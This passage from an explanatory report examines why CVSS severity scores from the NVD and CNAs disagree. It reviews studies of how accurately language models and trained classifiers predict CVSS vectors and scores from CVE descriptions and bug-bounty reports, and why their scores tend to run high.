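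Much of this comes from templates. Analysts at the CNAs said they reuse wording, so one description can cover several different flaws. For example, CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007 share a description, but one is a flaw in how the software follows file links and the other in how it manages privileges. Even in groups where the type of weakness and the affected product also matched, Microsoft's vectors varied in 75 of 159 groups (47%) and the NVD's in 62 (39%). Cisco's vectors were much more consistent, varying in 4 of 41 groups, compared with 9 for the NVD.

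These groups limit how accurate a model can be if it is given only the description. When two vulnerabilities have the same description but different vectors, a model that always gives the same answer for the same text must get at least one of them wrong, and more security knowledge would not prevent this.

### Which organisations score higher

When a CNA and the NVD disagree, vendors score about 0.3 points below the NVD on average, according to a regression by Zhang and colleagues. The regression starts every CNA about 1.5 points below the NVD, then adds about 1.2 points if the CNA is a vendor. The paper reports that vendors and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) tend to score about 1.2 points above the NVD, and security researchers about 1.1 points below it, but these figures are coefficients that compare one type of organisation with the others, not with the NVD.

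On this reading, CNAs generally score lower than the NVD, and vendors and CERTs come closest to it. The 40 IBM records fit this pattern. Under the CVSS formula, the NVD's score is higher than IBM's for 26 and lower for 9. Coutinho and colleagues (2024) also concluded, from ten CNAs, that the NVD generally scores higher. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, but their own coefficients support it. A model that scores somewhat below the NVD may therefore just be scoring like a typical CNA.

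The type of organisation is only a weak guide to any single record, because the regressions explain about 12% of the variation. For vendors, the coefficients imply that the odds of disagreement are about 2.7 times higher when the vendor publishes first than when the NVD does, possibly because vendors sometimes adopt a score that is already public.

### When both scores can be right

To find out why scores diverge, Zhang and colleagues contacted the NVD and six CNAs about disputed records, then discussed the answers with seven more experts at a meeting of FIRST's CVSS group. They identified eight causes.

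Three of these causes involve missing information. Descriptions often omit facts that a metric depends on, CNAs may have internal details that the NVD's analysts can't see, and CNAs that publish their reasoning tend to explain only unusual values, such as a High attack complexity. Two other causes involve how organisations compile the records. A CNA may submit wrong or incomplete data, and the NVD uses only part of the standard list of weakness types, so it may classify a flaw differently from the CNA.

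A sixth cause is ambiguity in the CVSS rules. A seventh is that organisations model risk differently, which matters when a flaw can be attacked in more than one way. One CNA described a flaw with a difficult route that depends on precise timing and an easy route that only affects availability. It scored the difficult route, which has the higher impact. An analyst who combines the ease of one route with the impact of the other is scoring an attack that isn't possible.

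Finally, severity records disagree because the same flaw can be more dangerous in one product than in another. Some versions of Linux turn on SELinux, a system of extra access controls, by default. If those controls make an attack harder, the distributor is right to give the flaw a lower score than the software's original developers did. Checking both scores against a single reference label would count one of them as wrong.

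The CNAs were explaining their own scores, so they had some reason to prefer explanations other than error. The researchers therefore also asked two analysts at a CNA to score two flaws they had exploited. For Dirty Pipe, a flaw in Linux, the analysts chose the same vector that the NVD, SUSE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published.

The other flaw was in runC, a program that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running software. The flaw lets an attacker inside a container take over the host machine. The scores from the published vectors are 7.5 for SUSE, 7.7 for Red Hat, and 8.6 for both the NVD and Canonical. SUSE and Red Hat rate the attack complexity High, while the NVD and Canonical rate it Low. The analysts also chose Low, perhaps because they had tested the attack on Ubuntu, which Canonical maintains.

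However, they rated Privileges Required as High because the attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. Red Hat, Canonical and the NVD had all rated it None, so agreement between three organisations does not prove that a label is right.

### What a model learns from one source

Conflicting labels affect models in training as well as in testing. Zhang and colleagues retrained CVSS-BERT, a small language model that predicts each metric from a description, and tested it separately on each CNA's labels. They first removed the test descriptions from the training data. Accuracy fell across the CNAs, and for User Interaction at Wordfence it was about 40% below the published baseline.

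That 40% applies to one metric at one CNA, and disagreement between the labels could account for most of it. The NVD and Wordfence differ on User Interaction in 45% of their shared records, so a model that perfectly imitated the NVD's analysts would be marked wrong on 45% of those records when tested against Wordfence's labels. A model can evidently learn one organisation's habits and still score poorly when tested on another's. Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained models to copy the habits of particular CNAs, and Zhang and colleagues report that these models reached more than 70% accuracy.

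A simple safeguard is to mark each answer against both the NVD's score and the CNA's. Suppose a model matches the NVD's severity level on 60% of a set of records, and the CNAs that issued those records match it on 55%. The model agrees with the NVD more often than the CNAs do, even though 60% looks poor on its own. Testing only on records where both sources agree would give cleaner labels but remove many of the difficult cases.

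### The NVD's scores since 2025

Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% of CNAs had a median difference of at least one metric, down from 48% in the earlier data. These percentages aren't comparable with the 73% above because they include vulnerabilities that only the CNA scored, each counted as agreement.

That choice matters because the NVD was scoring fewer vulnerabilities. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, the NVD informally adopted a policy in June 2025 of not scoring vulnerabilities that someone else had already scored, although inspectors still found duplicate scores in December. Each score the NVD left out would have counted as a match, so part of the improvement is probably just due to missing second scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions helped. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%,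 but in their regression each extra word was associated with only a 0.2% reduction in the odds of disagreement.

The NVD formally stopped routine second scoring in April 2026, but its analysts may still rescore a vulnerability if the existing score clearly conflicts with the CVSS rules or public information, or if a user asks. The IBM and HackerOne reports confirm that NVD analysts were still rating some 2026 vulnerabilities that a CNA had scored. Researchers who use these newer pairs of scores will probably overestimate disagreement, because analysts are now more likely to rescore records that look wrong.

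Many new records will have no NVD score. The NVD enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, according to NIST, and through the end of that year it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Even at 5,000 every month, it would cover only 60,000 a year, and disclosures for 2026 had already passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). NIST has also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

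CNAs and CISA fill most of the gap. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme included severity scores in their submissions, and CISA was scoring submissions that arrived without one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, CISA's enrichment programme and the NVD differ on only about 6% of metric values. However, the inspector general found that both used the same contractor, so their scores may not be fully independent.

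In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline measurements. Without these, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the records are getting better.

NIST has begun building a system of AI agents to help enrich the NVD's records, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), and it told the inspector general that it was exploring automated severity scoring. If models help produce future labels, another model's high score against those labels may partly reflect its similarity to those models. Labels from before 2025 largely avoid this problem, but today's models may have seen them during training.

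## Model scores from short vulnerability descriptions

Most benchmarks of severity scoring give a model a CVE description of a few sentences and compare the CVSS metrics it chooses with a published vector. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models this way on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. The most accurate, GPT-5, chose the published value for 79% of the metrics. Always choosing each metric's most common value would have been right 57% of the time.

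### Accuracy on each metric

The other five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt included two worked examples, because two worked better than zero, five or ten in a trial on 6,000 records. The labels came from the official CVE List for 2019 to 2024, so they are mostly the CNAs' scores rather than the NVD's.

The researchers withheld the CVE identifiers. In a trial on 1,000 records, including the identifier raised accuracy substantially, because the models could recall the published vector instead of working it out. Adding the type of weakness and the affected products made little difference.

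| Metric | GPT-5 accuracy | Most common value | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% | 56% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% | 56% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 47% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% | 44% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% | 27% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% | 5% |

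The last column compares GPT-5's error rate with that of the majority-class baseline. For example, the baseline is wrong on 32.2% of records for Scope and GPT-5 on 23.3%, so GPT-5 makes 27% fewer errors.

On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 beat the baseline of always choosing the most common value by less than one percentage point, and the other five models did worse than the baseline. GPT-5's accuracy on this metric is still among its highest because 84% of the records have the value Low. Availability has the lowest accuracy in the table, yet GPT-5 made only about half as many errors as the baseline on that metric.

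Averaged over the eight metrics, the other models ranged from 66% for Llama to 77% for Gemini, which beat GPT-5 on Attack Vector.

The NVD's analysts and the 20 largest CNAs agree on about 84% of metric values. GPT-5 came within five points of that rate using only the description. It did about as well as the analysts on Confidentiality, Integrity and User Interaction, but was 7 to 10 points behind on Attack Vector, Availability, Scope and Privileges Required. The comparison is rough because the records differ and analysts can read more than the description.

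### Errors that the models share

The six models often made the same mistakes. On Availability, all six were wrong on 28.7% of the records and GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so the other five were also wrong on about nine in ten of the records GPT-5 got wrong. For Attack Complexity, the paper reports that all six were wrong on 17.9% of the records but GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3%, so the two figures can't describe the same records. The overlap figures are best treated as approximate.

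Jafarikhah and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine the six models' answers, using the amount of agreement between the models as an extra input. On held-out records the combination averaged 79.5%, one point better than GPT-5 alone. Compared with the best single model for each metric, the gain ranged from 0.2 points for User Interaction to 3.1 for Scope. Asking several models and combining their answers therefore does little to prevent errors.

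Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and used disagreement between the models' majority answer and the answer key to flag suspicious questions. An automated check against outside sources found the key wrong in 238 of 998 flagged questions (24%) and correct in 653. These benchmarks cover much more than CVSS, but the result suggests that most errors shared by several models are the models' mistakes, not the labels'.

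Missing information probably explains many of the models' errors. Jafarikhah and colleagues asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample of records, and its answers often cited missing details, such as the privileges an attacker needs. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but the records also support this one. One NVD description reads, in full, "Stack-based Buffer Overflow in GitHub repository gpac/gpac prior to 2.3-DEV." The NVD's vector rates the flaw as exploitable over the network without user interaction, but the description gives no basis for either rating.

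That example comes from Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop, by training it further on labelled NVD records. All four of their trained systems, including this one, predicted Local and Required for the gpac flaw.

The fine-tuned model matched the NVD's severity level for 62% of descriptions in the shortest quarter, 70% in the next quarter and 74% in the two longest quarters. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy. These findings can both be true because the benefit of longer descriptions in the small-model study levels off at around 285 characters, and a correlation coefficient measures only a steady trend.

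### What examples teach a model

*Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, 2025) compared prompted models with a standard classifier trained to predict the metrics from each description's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier averaged 81%. The best of seven mostly small prompted models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, averaged 74%. Using Gemma for Attack Vector, Attack Complexity and User Interaction, and the classifier for the rest, raised the average to 84%.

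This comparison is limited because the prompted models were tested on the 1,000 newest records and the classifier on a random fifth of about 45,000 records from 2002 to 2025, so one test may have been easier. The paper also gives no majority-class baseline. Four of the seven prompted models were exactly 92% accurate on Attack Complexity, and five were 47% or 48% accurate on Privileges Required. Different models would produce such similar figures if they nearly always answered Low for the first metric and None for the second. If about 92% of the records are Low, 92% accuracy doesn't support Marchiori and colleagues' conclusion that models can safely score Attack Complexity.

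*AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison because it tested every method on the same records. It used about 27,000 NVD-scored vulnerabilities published between January 2023 and April 2024, and kept a fifth for testing. GPT-4o averaged 75.7% when the prompt gave only the name of a metric and its possible values. Adding the 24 most similar vulnerabilities from the training set, with their labels, raised the average to 91.5%. The best fine-tuned classifier reached 92.9%.

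GPT-4o scored 73% on Scope in the test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, but 95% with the 24 examples. Dixit and colleagues' trained systems also exceeded 90%. A description that mentions cross-site scripting normally contains enough information to score Scope if the rater knows the rule about browsers that many of the surveyed professionals missed, and a model can learn that rule from examples.

Privileges Required seems to be a different kind of problem, most likely because descriptions often don't say what access the attacker needs. That would explain why several trained systems stop at about the same score. GPT-4o with examples and the two best fine-tuned classifiers all scored between 85% and 86% on this metric, and Dixit and colleagues' model scored 79%. When that model got exactly one metric in a vector wrong, it was Privileges Required 38% of the time.

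The labels may also account for some of the improvement. Sanvito and colleagues used the NVD's labels, as did Dixit and colleagues. Jafarikhah and colleagues used labels from many CNAs, whose differing scoring habits are harder to learn.

Models do worse when they have to write the final score themselves. Marchiori and colleagues asked seven models for a score directly, and the average errors ranged from 1.06 to 3.51 points. Dixit and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, before fine-tuning, for a vector, a score and a severity level together. The score matched the one calculated from the model's own vector in only 3.4% of cases. The severity levels it gave were right 21% of the time, and 62% of them were Critical. Calculating the level from the vector instead raised accuracy to 44%, although the average error in the score grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

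### Memorised records and near-duplicates

A model could still rely on memorisation when the prompt leaves out the identifier, because the description is public and the model may have seen it in training next to its vector. Jafarikhah and colleagues used only records from before 2025, and four of their six models came out in 2025, so they acknowledge that they can't exclude some exposure. They also criticise Marchiori and colleagues for putting identifiers in the prompt, but the identifiers probably did little harm, because the test records in that study were too recent for the models to have seen.

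Sanvito and colleagues checked for memorisation by separately measuring accuracy on 875 test records whose scores appeared after GPT-4o's and Llama 3's training data ended. GPT-4o's accuracy with examples fell only from 91.5% to 90.9%. The accuracy of the two best fine-tuned classifiers fell slightly more, so the later records were probably harder. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of GPT-4o's result.

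This check does not deal with near-duplicates, however. Vendors reuse wording, so almost identical descriptions can appear weeks or months apart. If researchers split the records at random, some near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can answer correctly by copying the label from the training example.

To limit this, Dixit and colleagues trained their model on 40,436 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The model predicted the entire vector correctly for 63.9% of a sample of 1,000 other vulnerabilities from the training years, and for 48.8% of those from 2024. Its accuracy on severity levels also fell, from 76.3% to 69.9%.

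Near-duplicates may not explain the whole gap. The researchers used the same 1,000 vulnerabilities to choose which version of the model to keep, which inflates the first figure, and the mix of flaws may have changed in 2024. Still, a drop of 15 points suggests that random splits considerably overstate how well these systems would do on new vulnerabilities.

Sanvito and colleagues split their data at random, and their method searches the training set for the most similar descriptions. Part of GPT-4o's rise to 91.5% may therefore come from near-duplicates. Copying from an old record is a sensible way to score a new one, but in a random split the matching record may be newer than the one being tested, so a team scoring vulnerabilities as they appear wouldn't have it.

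### Rare values and the pull towards 9.8

Skewed data can hide a model's failure on uncommon values. In the 2024 test data, the NVD rated Attack Complexity High for 5.7% of vulnerabilities, but Dixit and colleagues' model did so for only 1.8%. Even if all its High ratings were correct, the model missed more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that the NVD rated High. The NVD rated Availability Low for 9% of vulnerabilities and the model did so for 0.2%, which means it missed nearly all of them.

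Balanced accuracy exposes this problem by averaging the accuracy for each value. A model that always answers Low for Attack Complexity gets 100% on the Low cases and 0% on the High ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. In the University of Otago master's thesis *High Accuracy, Low Understanding*, Airey (2026) trained several text classifiers related to BERT, an older type of language model, to predict CVSS metrics. Balanced accuracy showed that all of them were weak on rare values, which the headline accuracy had concealed.

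These errors also push the scores toward 9.8, which is Critical. In Dixit and colleagues' test data, the most common values are Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, None for Privileges Required and User Interaction, Unchanged for Scope, and High for all three impacts. A vector with all of these values scores 9.8. The NVD gave that score to 10.5% of the vulnerabilities, while the fine-tuned model gave it to 20%.

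A model that falls back on common metric values when a description is vague will tend to rate flaws too high. Dixit and colleagues' model scored vulnerabilities 0.33 points above the NVD on average, and the NVD agreed with only 49% of its Critical ratings. The model gave a Low rating to only 11% of the flaws the NVD rated Low. One description said a malicious user could create an account through "a remote administrative service". The NVD inferred that the attacker needs high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2, but the model chose None for required privileges and scored it 9.8.

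Models could avoid some of these guesses by answering "don't know" when the description is insufficient. Sanvito and colleagues allowed that answer for any metric. With 24 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave it in about 1% of cases and Llama 3 never did.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Airey also used several methods to estimate which words in a description influenced a classifier's prediction. Correct predictions often depended on indirect cues instead of text that justified the value under the CVSS rules. For example, a classifier might learn that exploiting flaws in a certain product usually requires no privileges, and predict None whenever the product's name appears. That prediction would often be right, but it would be wrong for a flaw in that product that only an administrator can exploit.

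Word counting alone can score nearly as well as a language model in these benchmarks. Dixit and colleagues compared their language model with a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a description, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The classifier chose the right severity level for 67.1% of the 2024 vulnerabilities, compared with 69.9% for the language model, and the entire vector for 44.1%, compared with 48.8%. Always answering Medium would have given the right severity level for 48.6%. Most of the language model's improvement over that baseline therefore requires no understanding of how an attack works.

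A flaw in RoboDK, a robot simulation program, shows how a learned association can produce a wrong score. The description mentions a heap-based buffer overflow, a memory error that often lets an attacker run code, but the only effect it lists is that the flaw "may crash the application". The NVD scored the flaw 3.3. The fine-tuned model rated all three impacts High, as it would for a typical overflow, and scored it 7.8. If the overflow had let an attacker run code, the benchmark would have counted the same ratings as correct.

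Even when Dixit and colleagues' model gave the right severity level, its vector had at least one wrong metric 30% of the time.

Airey studied trained classifiers, so the findings don't establish that larger prompted models reason the same way. In a user study in the thesis, people were also uncertain about similar cases, which Airey attributes partly to vague descriptions. Airey recommends using these models to draw attention to ambiguity and having an expert make the decision.

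### Early reports and code

A CVE description is a summary written after someone has investigated the flaw, and models do worse on earlier evidence. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) took a small classifier trained on NVD descriptions and tested it on public reports from before each flaw had a CVE identifier. Its average error was 1.31 points, compared with 0.89 on NVD descriptions. They then built a system for early reports that removes irrelevant sentences, then uses a language model to score four of the metrics and a trained classifier to score the others. It reduced the average error to 0.72 on 851 reports, so the early reports did contain useful evidence.

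Code snippets were much less useful. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the College of William & Mary, Cisco and Microsoft, had models score vulnerable C and C++ code from Big-Vul, a public dataset. The snippets were only 50 to 300 characters long, and the models had to give an overall score rather than a vector.

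The study reports mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and published scores. The lowest error was 3.08, from GPT-4o mini with three examples and a fixed answer format. This was barely better than giving every snippet the average score, which would have produced an error of about 3.2, because the published scores in that test had a standard deviation of 1.79 and the error would equal its square.

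The paper recommends CodeLlama 7B to companies that can't send their code to a cloud service. The data don't support this, because the model's error was around 7 in the better configurations, more than twice that of the constant guess. Big-Vul is public, so the models may also have seen some of the answers in training, and the researchers treat their results as an upper bound.

The failure may be due as much to the task as to the models. A few lines of code rarely show whether an attacker can reach them over a network or what data the program handles. The result is weak evidence of how a model would perform if it could inspect the whole program.

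### Newer models and how researchers test them

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in the three studies that prompted models with CVE descriptions. GPT-4o and Phi-3.5-mini date from 2024. Berriche and colleagues included newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their audit, which covers vulnerability scoring and many other security tasks.

The researchers found that details of the testing procedure can affect scores more than differences between models do. One benchmark stopped recording a model's output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered. Fixing this raised its score by 86 percentage points. When the researchers applied the same procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

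A similar problem may have affected the code-snippet study, where OpenAI's gpt-oss had a mean squared error of 32 to 38. Answering 0 every time would have given an error of about 40. Such a poor result could mean that the test software misread the model's answers.

Models released since GPT-5 would probably do better at scoring vulnerabilities from CVE descriptions. In the test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 9 points on both Confidentiality and Integrity, but by less than 3 on Attack Complexity. Further gains will be harder where the description omits the fact that determines the score, unless the model can also read the original report or advisory.

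## Model scores from full bug reports, and why they run high

A full bug report includes much of what a CVE description leaves out, such as steps to reproduce the flaw and often working attack code. It also includes the reporter's account of how much damage the flaw could do. Feng and colleagues gave eight models 240 such reports from Huntr, and the best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of them. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.2%. The models' scores were too high more often than too low.

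The severity level counted as correct here is the one the vendor and the reporter agreed on, and other experts often disagree with it. In a small sample of Huntr's records, the NVD's analysts chose the same level as Huntr only 45% of the time.

### Accuracy across models and prompts

In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model to act as a security expert and give a CVSS score. In the second, they asked it to choose a vector first and then calculate the score. The other two were the same prompts with one worked example added. Because DeepSeek-R1 already reasons step by step, they tested it only with the two simpler prompts, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt. They also fine-tuned the four smallest models on 4,041 other reports from Huntr and HackerOne.

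| Model | Accuracy on severity level, worst to best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.6% to 49.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.8% to 49.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% to 45.4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.8% to 45.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% to 43.8% | 47.1%, then 56.3% with more training |
| Gemma 7B | 21.3% to 42.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% to 38.8% | 50.0% |
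| Mistral 7B | 13.3% to 37.1% | 47.5% |

The prompt made little difference to GPT-4o, whose results all fall within the margin of error of about six points. The smallest models improved a lot with the worked example, but mainly because it stopped them giving unusable answers. With the simplest prompt, Mistral answered a different question for 116 of the 240 reports, and Llama 3.1 8B refused to score 70.

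A much simpler model that only counts words and word pairs reached 42.9% when trained to predict the score, and 36.3% when trained to predict the severity level directly. The best language models beat the higher result by less than seven percentage points.

The 56.3% for Qwen is probably too high, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using results on the same 240 reports. Still, three of the four small models did better after fine-tuning than with any prompt. Some of what the models learned may be Huntr's own scoring habits.

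Accuracy also depended on the type of flaw. Across all the prompted and fine-tuned models, median accuracy was 63% for access control flaws and 29% for flaws that let an attacker upload a dangerous file. Cross-site scripting, which professionals themselves score inconsistently, was among the five hardest types and accounts for 69 of the benchmark's 240 reports.

### How strongly the scores lean upward

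All 30 combinations scored at least 45.4% of the reports above Huntr's rating, and the worst did so for 91.0%. The lower figure isn't evidence of bias, because an unbiased rater who seldom hit the exact score would also be too high about half the time. The highest share of reports that any combination scored too low was 47.9%. If that was the same combination that scored 45.4% too high, its errors were nearly balanced. The models as a group therefore tend to score too high, but how much depends heavily on the model and prompt.

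Many of the errors were large. The most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average, and every combination was off by more than three points on at least 14.6% of reports. Depending on the combination, between 5% and 42% of the ratings were at least two severity levels away from Huntr's.

The evidence is clearer for Low-severity flaws. When the prompt included a worked example but no instructions to reason step by step, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Each model rated at most ten reports Low, and picking ten at random would yield about one correct answer (10 × 25/240), so a Low rating from these models was almost no guide to whether Huntr had rated the flaw Low. Seven of the eight models also rated too many reports High, up to 123 when the correct number was 77.

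Some models may avoid the lowest and highest ratings, which would make them overrate Low flaws and underrate Critical ones. Qwen, for example, rated only 2 reports Critical when 43 were. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 46 reports Critical and still missed the Low ones.

### Arithmetic slips and errors of judgement

When a model gives both a vector and a score, researchers can check whether an error is in the vector or in the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave a score of 9.8 for a vector that should have produced 10.0. DeepSeek-R1 used a value it attributed to memory of the official calculator, and Llama used an invented numerical weight for Scope. These errors lowered the score, so they don't help explain why scores run high. Ordinary software can easily prevent them by calculating the score from the model's vector.

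Mistakes in the vector are harder to fix. To find out why models make them, Feng and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on four reports: one on a flaw that lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder, two on flaws that let an attacker run commands or code, and the only report in the benchmark rated None. They concluded that models treat possible harm as demonstrated harm, large harm as a change of Scope, and missing information as the worst case.

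### Possible harm and the reporter's incentive

The first flaw lets an attacker overwrite files and, the reporter noted, plant login keys or a program for controlling the server. Huntr's vector lists the loss of confidentiality as None, because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the confidentiality loss High. DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files lets an attacker run code, which exposes data.

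CVSS allows that reasoning in some cases. FIRST tells analysts to count the final outcome that they are "confident an attacker is able to achieve". In its example of a web server that leaks an administrator's password, only confidentiality counts. If a user who is already logged in to the machine obtains the same password, FIRST rates all three impacts High, because that user can clearly use it. An analyst therefore has to check whether the report establishes the next step of the attack, which the phrase "could lead to" doesn't do.

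Reporters have a financial reason to describe those next steps. Under the public pay scale in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), a Low finding earns $250, a Medium one $2,000, a High one $5,000 and a Critical one $10,000. A Medium finding pays eight times as much as a Low one, and the models were worst at recognising Low findings. Reporters surveyed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) ranked money highest among the benefits of bug bounties.

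Some reporters seem to exaggerate severity. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) interviewed 17 open-source maintainers who had used Huntr. Eleven had received reports that overstated the severity, and one said people would "check off all the maximums" to see whether they could get away with it. But six said the reported severity was usually about right.

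Bounty platforms can limit the effect of exaggeration by refusing to score speculation. Intigriti, for example, bases severity by default on the attack its staff reproduced from the report, not on what that attack might lead to.

It isn't clear how much of the models' error comes from the reporter's account of impact, because Feng and colleagues didn't compare scores with and without the impact section across the benchmark. They did ask DeepSeek-R1 how the reports would have to change to justify the agreed scores, and it suggested removing the features they suspected of causing the errors, but this is weak evidence. Models can also score too high without a reporter's account, as Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model did on short CVE descriptions.

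### Large harm and Scope

Feng and colleagues tested whether models mistake large harm for a change of Scope, using an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The specification rates Scope as Unchanged because Word and the files it can open are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the impact "crosses the application boundary" into the operating system.

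People make this mistake too. Wunder and colleagues surveyed professionals, and more than a third chose Changed for the Acrobat flaw, which raises its score from 7.8 to 8.6. All eight models made the mistake, which is a worse rate, but on only one example.

The models' answer would also be correct for some applications. FIRST describes a web application that lets users read and change only the files in its own folder. If a flaw in that application gives an attacker access to the operating system's files, Scope changes because the application was enforcing its own boundary. Scoring Scope correctly therefore requires knowing what the application normally allows, which can't be inferred from the amount of damage.

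### Missing information and the evidence a low score needs

The third confusion arises when a report omits something that a metric depends on. Models often flagged a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher score, and GPT-4o's output explicitly cited caution as the reason. Feng and colleagues consider this an error because they read CVSS as treating missing information as unknown.

The official guidance supports assuming the worst in some cases but not in others. When nobody knows how other programs will use a vulnerable library, FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. For example, a flaw in a library that converts images should get an attack vector of Network, because a program might pass it images from strangers on the internet. A model that makes this assumption is following the rules. But analysts should be confident of the impacts they count, so a model shouldn't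 rate confidentiality High just because the report doesn't rule out a leak.

The NVD's analysts don't always choose the higher value when in doubt, despite their worst-case policy. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), an analyst who was unsure whether a flaw changed Scope chose Unchanged, the lower value.

Missing information affects low scores most because a low score depends on what an attacker can't do. Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or a victim's help, and the only harm is a minor data leak. That flaw scores 5.3, which is Medium. If a victim has to click something, the score falls to 4.3, which is still Medium. The score falls to Low, at 3.5, only if the attacker also needs an ordinary user account.

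A rater can justify that 3.5 only by knowing that the attacker needs an account, that the attack fails unless the victim acts, that the leak is minor, and that the attacker can't alter data or disrupt the service. Reporters have little reason to establish any of this, because they are trying to prove that their attack works. A rater who fills each gap with the more serious possibility will almost never rate a bug Low.

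Missing information doesn't always raise scores. The report about overwriting files omits who can call the vulnerable function. Some models' ratings used a different attack vector from Huntr's label, so the omission moved their scores in opposite directions.

### How the NVD's analysts would score on the same test

The maintainers who negotiate Huntr's labels with reporters may not know much about security. Ayala and colleagues interviewed 17 of them, and 14 had no security background. Reporters' own ratings are no more reliable. At Mozilla, the person who filed the bug assigned over 97% of the severity ratings, and *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) found that these were generally inconsistent with the security team's. Longer reports were more likely to have the wrong rating.

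NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev* (2023) lists 20 vulnerabilities with both Huntr's vector and the one NVD's analysts chose, so we can also score human experts against Huntr's labels. The two agreed on 119 of 160 metric values (74%), but on the whole vector for only four vulnerabilities. The table converts the vectors to scores with the CVSS formula and compares the analysts with Feng and colleagues' 30 combinations of model and prompt.

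| Compared with Huntr's rating | NVD analysts, 20 vulnerabilities | Models, 240 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same severity level | 45% | 13.3% to 49.6% |
| Score too high | 50% | 45.4% to 91.0% |
| Score too low | 30% | 7.2% to 47.9% |

The best models matched Huntr about as often as the NVD's analysts did. The analysts' 45% match rate is based on only 20 vulnerabilities, so its margin of error is about 22 points either way, and the models scored different flaws. Still, the comparison suggests that an accuracy near 50% reflects the labels as much as the models. It also suggests that scoring half of Huntr's reports too high is not unusual, though a model that does so for 91% of them clearly has a problem.

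When the analysts disagreed with Huntr, they chose the more severe value for Attack Complexity in all nine cases, but the less severe value for the three impact metrics in 15 of 21. Reporters can exaggerate impact more easily than any other part of the score, so Huntr's labels may include some of that exaggeration. If so, the benchmark understates how much the models overrate impact, because it marks a model correct when its rating matches an exaggerated label.

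Feng and colleagues found similar conflicts in the four reports they used in a separate trial with newer models. Huntr and the NVD agreed on the report about overwriting files. Huntr scored the other three 9.3, 9.4 and 8.1, while the NVD scored them 8.8, 9.8 and 3.5.

The scores of 8.1 and 3.5 are for a website that lets users change their account's email address without entering their password. According to Feng and colleagues, Huntr's score counts a full account takeover that the reporter never claimed. The people who negotiated that score appear to have rated possible harm rather than demonstrated harm, which the researchers criticise models for doing.

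### What a newer model still gets wrong

Newer models would probably do better on the 240 reports than the eight tested, which date from early 2025 or before. GPT-5 clearly beat GPT-4o on most metrics when scoring CVE descriptions. Feng and colleagues doubt that newer models would change the results much, because the more capable models in their test were not more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, but that difference is within the margin of error.

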